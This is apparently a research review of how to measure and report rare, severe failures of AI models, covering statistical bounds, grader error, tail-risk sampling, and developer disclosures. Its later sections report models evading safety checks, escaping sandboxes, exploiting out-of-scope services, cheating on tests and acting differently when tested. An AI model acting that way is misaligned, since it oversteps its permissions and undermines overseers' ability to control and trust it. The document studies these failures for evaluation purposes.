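Clustering also affects pass^k, because evaluators calculate it from repeated runs of the same tasks. If model A has a severe-failure rate of 2% and its failures are random, its pass^k for 50 runs is 36%. If A instead always fails on the same 2% of tasks and never on the others, its pass^k is 98%. A model with a high pass^k can therefore still fail every time on a few tasks. The two versions of A would be equally likely to get through 50 different tasks chosen at random without a severe failure.

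Real agents' failures can cluster strongly on particular tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 tasks in one category three times. It got 54% of the tasks right at least once and 31% right all three times. If every task had been equally hard and all attempts independent, the 54% figure would imply a success rate of about 23% per attempt, and the model would have got only about 1% of the tasks right all three times.

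For this reason, evaluators should apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results, instead of applying them once to the overall rate. Even this may not be enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated runs can share other conditions, such as a prompt template or stored data from earlier runs. It recommends comparing the observed results with those expected from independent runs, and investigating any large gap before treating the runs as independent.

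### Severity-weighted scores

A severity-weighted score multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by a weight for its seriousness and adds up the results. Evaluators can use this single number to rank models and track progress. If the weights are proportional to actual harm, the score also measures expected harm per run, which is what someone needs to know to minimise total harm.

The weights are hard to choose. Suppose an evaluator counts 83 as a minor failure with a weight of 1 and 41 as a severe failure with a weight of w. Model A's penalty is 0.02 × w and model B's is 0.5 × 1, so A is worse if w is above 25 and better if it is below. Measuring the models can't determine whether one severe failure is as bad as 25 minor ones, but the evaluator can report this break-even value so that readers who disagree about the weights can still use the result.

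With Rabanser and colleagues' weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. That may be reasonable if the worst violation is a wrong refund, but it is hard to defend if the worst is the loss of a company's records and the mildest is a formatting mistake.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. They advise benchmark designers to explain whether the steps on a severity scale are equal, grow rapidly or mark a catastrophic threshold. As an illustration, they convert failure rates into money and estimate that a medium-sized platform would face liabilities of roughly $10,000 a year. This conversion makes different harms comparable, but it requires someone to assign a monetary value to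 each one.

Any average also lets good ordinary results compensate for a catastrophe. If model A's usual score rose from 91 to 92 while its score on severe failures fell from 41 to 0, its average would still rise from 90 to 90.16. Giving severe failures more weight means ordinary results must improve more to compensate, but it doesn't rule this out. A limit on severe failures does rule it out, and Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as such a limit. Setting the limit is also a value judgement, but it is easier to see than a weight inside a formula.

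### Consistency and severity in the Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or software, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task five times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If success means avoiding a severe failure, model A scores (2 × 0.98 − 1)² ≈ 0.92 when its failures are random, and 1 when it always fails on the same 2% of tasks. Consistency therefore shows whether a developer can locate the failures, but not how serious they are. Five runs are also too few for an accurate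 score, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Safety combines the compliance measure from the first section with a harm score. Compliance counts a violation even if it did no damage. For example, an airline agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity breaks a rule even if the caller was the real customer. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations. It is meant to distinguish between agents like the two in the team's example. Both complete 80% of their file-management tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

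The harm score can mislead when reported alone, because it averages only over tasks with a violation. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of its tasks and no other violations has a harm score of 0. If it also starts committing low-severity violations in another 9% of tasks, its average severity drops from 1 to 0.325 and its harm score rises to 0.675, even though its behaviour has become worse. The drop in compliance from 99% to 90% shows the decline.

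Rabanser and colleagues applied the framework to 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in overall reliability. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Safety improved more. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem across all models.

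The same researchers used an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing language models. They asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity as well as averages. But their severity ratings came from a language model, which can make mistakes, and the customer-service test had only 26 tasks after the team removed those with known errors.

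## How rare a failure can a test detect?

A test needs about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Repeated runs on the same items add less information than the same number of independent runs, and when failures are very rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the model's. Newer methods can estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure, but their assumptions are hardest to check for the rarest failures.

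### What zero failures rules out

Suppose a model fails severely with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. After 1,000 clean runs, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean runs.

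| True failure rate | Clean runs needed to rule it out | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Chance that 10,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99% | 90% |

The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A model that never fails and a model that fails once in 5,000 runs can both produce 1,000 clean runs, which gives both a bound of 0.3%. The bound also doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, since that probability would also depend on what evaluators knew about the model before the test.

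Model A, which fails severely in 2% of its runs, has a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without a severe failure. If it did, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3%, which is above the true rate of 2%. A reader who saw only "no severe failures in 100 runs" might assume that the model never fails severely. It takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe failure.

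Each observed failure raises the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. A developer who sees one failure in 300,000 runs can therefore no longer claim a rate below 1 in 100,000. To support that claim, the developer would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no further failures.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more runs than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. Comparing models also takes many runs. According to Kaur, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. By contrast, fewer than 300 runs without a failure are enough to rule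 out a 1% failure rate for a single model.

### Why repeated runs of the same items count for less

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but if a model fails only on certain items, repeating the others doesn't help detect those failures. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per item and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same item. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table applies this to 1,000 clean runs, ten on each of 100 items.

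| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (failures are random) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 1 (an item always fails or never does) | 100 | 3% |

The middle row is only approximate. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from item to item and gives a bound of about 0.43%. If a test finds no failures, evaluators can't tell whether failures cluster, so they can't tell which row applies. The cautious choice is to count items instead of runs, which gives a bound of 3%.

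Kaur uses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model to show that a failure rate depends on whether you count prompts or answers. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive answers, though, and the published figures are consistent with anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful answers out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

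### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound shows which failure rates a test can exclude. Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief about a model. Suppose a reader thinks that a model's failure rate is either p or half of p. A clean test multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The table applies this to a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and a reader who starts at 50%. The last column gives the number of clean runs needed to cut the odds tenfold.

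| Higher rate (p) | Belief in the higher rate after 520 clean runs | Clean runs needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

So AdvBench is large enough to provide strong evidence about common failures, but it provides almost none about rare ones. A developer who can do at most 100,000 runs cannot even halve the odds for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for such failures, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

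The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. A test with no failures then has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 runs if an unsafe model fails once in 100 runs, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000.

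These numbers also depend on comparing p with half of p. Telling whether the rate is p or practically zero takes about half as many runs.

Kaur states in the abstract that, above a certain failure rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true of the amount of evidence, but readers could easily assume that the two results favour different rates. In 520 prompts, the expected number of failures is 5.2 at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at a rate of 0.5%. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does.

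Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, can provide much more evidence per attempt. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third, so a high success rate isn't enough to make a test informative. Testers also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the previous answers. To find out how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, they need to try it on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report the result of this check.

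### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

So far, the calculations have assumed that evaluators recognise every failure. In large tests, the grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In a million outputs:

| | Real failures | Good outputs |
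|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 998,900 |

Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are real. The measured failure rate is 0.109%, almost 11 times the true rate, although the grader is right about 99.9% of the time.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content that users see. If θ (theta) is the true rate, r the share of violations the grader catches and f the share of good items it wrongly flags, then:

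- measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)
- θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The second line, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000 in the example, but only if evaluators know f almost exactly. If they estimate it at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate more than doubles to 2.1 in 10,000. If they estimate it at 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 100,000 good outputs.

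*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the grader barely distinguishes failures from good outputs, because r − f is then close to zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has a grader that flags too much. The paper reports the corrected rate only as a secondary check, alongside the uncorrected rate and a lower bound based on violations that software can verify.

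Having people check the flagged outputs is often easier. In the example, they would read 1,090 outputs instead of a million and confirm 90 failures. Dividing by 0.9, the share of failures the grader catches, gives the correct total of 100. The human check removes the false alarms, but the evaluators still need to know that share.

The share of failures a grader catches matters most when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns, and concludes that a reported rate of 0% cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If the grader's catch rate, r, has been measured, the rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (n × r), where n is the number of runs. After 1,000 unflagged runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.33% for a grader that catches 90% of failures and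 1.5% for one that catches 20%.

### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reaches lower rates by deliberately producing more failures, then weighting each one by how much less likely it would have been under normal conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to the answers a model gives to a particular query:

1. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers.
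2. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a grader marks the harmful ones.
3. They divide the probability that the original model would give each harmful answer by the probability that the unsafe version would give it.
4. They add up these ratios and divide by the total number of answers, harmless ones included.

Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

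In tests on five models, the method generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This supports the method for rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The tests can't confirm its lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion. The main comparison also left out queries whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answers.

The same experiments show how much a single attempt per request can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 samples each, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one answer that the grader marked as harmful. But with that many samples, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would be expected to flag about 63% of the requests by mistake. The grader must have made such mistakes less often for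 Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged only 17.9% of requests, but this doesn't show how many of the flags for the other models were correct.

The results also depend heavily on wording. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 45% chance when the request was paraphrased. A precise estimate for one query may therefore be little help in predicting the risk from similar ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

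Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. They turned school maths problems into nine templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. A model answered each version several times, and the most common answer counted. Their method works as follows:

1. Start by sampling all versions equally often.
2. Find which names and numbers are most common among the failures, and sample them more often in the next round.
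3. After ten rounds, mix the new sampling pattern with the original one so that no version is left out.
4. Weight each failure by how likely its version was under equal sampling, divided by how likely it was under the new pattern.

The approach works because failures cluster. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, equal sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this method for an equally precise estimate. That saving required a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Most savings were between about 1.2 and 10 times, and a few cases had none. The method may help less with the single answers that users usually receive, because they fail less predictably.

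"Five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% accuracy, or 1 failure in 100,000, but the lowest failure rate the paper reports measuring is about 1 in 3,900. Where no failures appeared, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053%, which is 5.3 divided by a million draws. The number is 5.3 instead of 3 because they use a two-sided 99% interval. The method also needs failures to start adapting, because a round without any leaves the sampling pattern unchanged.

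### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Sampling more failures can itself be dangerous if an agent can do real damage during the test. An alternative is to look at how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

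1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, even if it is tiny.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

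For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the converted scale means it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The chance of a harmful answer should therefore be about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

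Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

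Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. None of the tests involved a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, so they don't show that a forecast from 1,000 queries would hold for a billion.

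Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One possible explanation is that the evaluation lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. The line would then describe only the more common prompts, and extending it would not correct the forecast.

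### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Their main version uses only adjustments aimed at lowering a prompt's risk. This matters because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without this restriction, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

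They tested the training in a game where a small language model has to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. In a second test, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, it fell by a factor of 14. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by less, by factors of about 8 and 4.

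Ordinary training to reduce risk cut the squared error by a factor of 15 on the grid but less than 6 in the password game, so the new method had a clear advantage in only one of the two tests. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

Training against a risk measure can also make the measure less trustworthy. The password game measured only whether the first word of an answer revealed the password, so a model could have learned to reveal it later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model. The original version revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

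### Test inputs and real use

All these methods describe failures on the kinds of inputs evaluators can sample. If a model fails only on requests that users often make but the test almost never includes, even a million runs without a failure put no upper limit on its failure rate in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble deliberate attacks.

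Developers can reduce the mismatch by sampling queries from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But attackers adapt to a model's defences, and people find new uses for the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from only the mildest kind of attack in the password game, the squared error of the original model's forecasts rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training still improved the forecasts about as much as before, but this training relied on samples of the attacks the model would face later.

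A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur notes that many prompts may then provide little more evidence than one, because all the answers come from the same decision to behave well. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that even a model good at recognising tests would occasionally be wrong, so a method that could measure extremely small probabilities might expose the model. The center is therefore trying to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without first finding an input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. At the time of writing, the center's experiments had not produced better estimates than importance sampling.

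## What do AI developers and evaluators report now?

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish rates for some rare failures, including one rate below 1 in 10,000. But the summaries and news reports that most people see often give these rates without the number of tests, a severity rating or an upper bound. Two prominent outside measures, METR's time horizons and MLCommons' AILuminate grades, are based on how often a model fails and count mild and severe failures equally.

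### Two rare-failure rates

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is more than 200 pages long, so many readers probably see only the summary at the front. Anthropic reports in the summary that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks during internal use, and occasionally launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions".

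This figure describes only what the monitoring caught. It looks like an upper bound, but it isn't the highest rate compatible with the evidence, and the monitoring may have missed some cases. The number of cases caught is also unclear, since Anthropic would have caught fewer than 100 if it monitored a million completions but may have caught thousands if it monitored 100 million.

A completion is one piece of model output, and an agent can produce dozens of them in a single job. If exactly 0.01% of completions contained a failure, and failures were independent, a job of 50 completions would have a 0.5% chance of including at least one failure. Anthropic calls the workarounds "rare" and the unchecked helper agents "very rare", but gives one figure for both. Under the European convention for medicine leaflets, both would be "very rare", because that label applies to anything below 1 in 10,000.

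According to the summary, monitoring also found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. If the monitoring caught every case, a reader could use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate of such behavior, but would need to know how many completions Anthropic had monitored.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security testing, to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. One evaluation tests whether the model attacks a service it has no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model "avoided exploiting an out-of-scope service in 99.93% of tests". With safety instructions added, the figure was 100%.

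Reporting success rates makes the improvement look small. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports a 94.49% success rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the rise to 99.93% is about 5 percentage points. The failure rate fell nearly 80-fold, from 551 to 7 per 10,000 tests.

Help Net Security doesn't give the number of tests, but a 99.93% success rate requires at least 1,334 if every test counts equally, because one failure in fewer tests would round to a lower rate. One failure in 1,400 tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.34% on the failure rate, while ten failures in 14,000 give about 0.12%. If the perfect score with safety instructions came from 1,400 tests, the upper bound would still be about 0.21%. That many tests would be too few to show that the instructions made any difference.

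### One model, two very different rates

Mythos 5.1 failed much more often in another test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. In most scenarios, the agent could solve the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them.

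That is over 2,000 times the 0.01% from internal monitoring. The two figures cover different behaviours, but much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of tasks in each denominator. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke violations, whereas most internal work does little to provoke them. A reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how often the model oversteps its limits in ordinary use.

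The same test gave 39% for Mythos 5, 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the model Anthropic released in November 2026. The large drops are clear, but the gap between the last two models is only about four scenarios in 1,800. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2 is about 2.3% to 3.9%, so the result is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5.

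Mythos 5.2 also generated text saying it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Testing more scenarios would narrow the interval but would not solve that problem.

### Severity in words

Developers often describe severity in words. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to speed up the pages of a web app. The same announcement describes Opus 5.5 as "much less likely" than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. The second claim matters more to someone worried about severe failures, but only the first comes with numbers that a reader can check. (Even 39 successes out of 40 are compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.)

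Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 specifies a level of severity. In its summary, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards). The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

The Mythos 5.1 summary also describes an incident in which the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. The company also raised its assessment of the risk of the worst outcome, catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers can't tell from these labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

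Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives more detail on what went wrong. It sorts examples into four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool

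Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judges that they had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Such a comparison helps readers rank the incidents, but readers can't estimate how likely another incident is from a list of examples, because the number of examples depends on how much the company investigated.

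In tests of dangerous capabilities, the highest scores are the most worrying. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's biological-risk results for Mythos 5.2. No team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and in one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. The maximum and the counts are more useful than an average would be, since one feasible plan could be enough to cause harm. But thezvi objects that Anthropic does not make clear how high the numbers would have to be to cross its next risk threshold.

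The table shows how these results appear in the summaries, announcements and news reports. A full system card can contain details that its summary leaves out.

| Result | Published form | Failures | Attempts | Severity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evading safety checks | Fewer than 0.01% of completions | Not stated | Not stated | Described, not graded | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1 reading files outside a tester's sandbox | One incident | 1 | Not stated | Low | Not stated |
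| Mythos 5.2 using files or credentials outside a weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | Not stated | More than 1,800 | Not graded | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Cyber and an out-of-scope service | Avoided it in 99.93% of tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not graded | Not stated |
| Opus 5.5 speeding up a web app | 39 of 40 succeeded | 1 | 40 | Not graded | Not stated |
| Opus 5.5 and jailbreaks | No evidence of a critical one | 0 | Not stated | Critical | Not stated |
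| Opus 5.5 on election integrity | Slightly lower than Opus 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not graded | Within the margin of error |

Only the election result is reported with a statement about uncertainty, and that result is an ordinary comparison of scores. In the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic similarly describes the model's net accuracy on factual questions as below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". In both summaries, Anthropic mentions uncertainty where it might account for a small difference between scores, but not for the rare failures, where the uncertainty is largest relative to the rate.

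### Counts and rates from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one of its 2026 results as 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. From these three numbers, a reader can calculate that 8.2% of runs contained at least one such action, and that those runs averaged 1.9 each. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 8.2% would be about 4% to 15%.

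The two counts also show that the actions clustered. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across the 122 runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. The total alone would make the problem look more widespread than it was, and the number of affected runs alone wouldn't show that some runs contained more than one action.

The institute reported another result as percentages. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs, a reader couldn't tell whether these percentages meant 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model, or 140 and 30 in 480. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be about 1% to 17% with 48 runs and 4% to 9% with 480.

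### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

To find these lengths, METR runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

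P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

A larger β (beta) means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven. A reader who saw only the 50% horizon might assume that the model could be trusted with half a day's work.

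The two values imply a β of about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes and the 98% horizon about 22 seconds. The 98% figure should not be taken literally, because a few faulty test items can distort the fit most when tasks are very short and error rates are small. Still, it shows how far an 80% success rate is from the reliability that many jobs require.

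Even at the 80% horizon, one run in five fails. If failures are independent, a model given five such tasks has about a 33% chance of completing them all. Every failure also counts the same toward the horizon, whether the model stops with an error message or deletes the user's files.

METR reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task as intended. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success because the model passed the test, or exclude it.

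Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if those runs are excluded. The 50% horizon would be shorter than an hour, longer than an hour or exactly an hour, respectively. Publishing several horizons makes this choice visible, but none of them shows how often the model cheated. A reader concerned about severe failures may care more about that rate than about the horizon.

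### AILuminate's grades

The AILuminate benchmark expresses rates of unsafe answers in words. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops shared tests for AI, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to elicit dangerous or otherwise unwanted answers in 12 categories, including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, privacy and hate. A group of specially trained language models classifies each answer as violating the rules or not, and people check a small percentage of the answers.

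The chatbot receives an overall grade and a grade for each category. Apart from the top grade, the scale depends on a reference system, which shows how often existing models give violating answers. The last column assumes that the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Rate of violating answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
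| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

In this example, two chatbots could both be graded Very Good even if one gives ten times as many violating answers as the other. A chatbot graded Good might give 300 violating answers to 10,000 such prompts. The grade describes how the chatbot compares with other systems, but a reader could easily take "Good" to mean that the chatbot is safe.

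The separate grades for each category help a buyer see whether a weakness concerns copyright or weapons, but mild and severe violations still count equally within each grade.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that the results apply only to the hazards and uses that the benchmark covers, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. They also list as limitations the uncertainty in the automatic judges and the restriction of each test to one prompt and one answer. Because of this restriction, the benchmark misses harm that develops over a long conversation.

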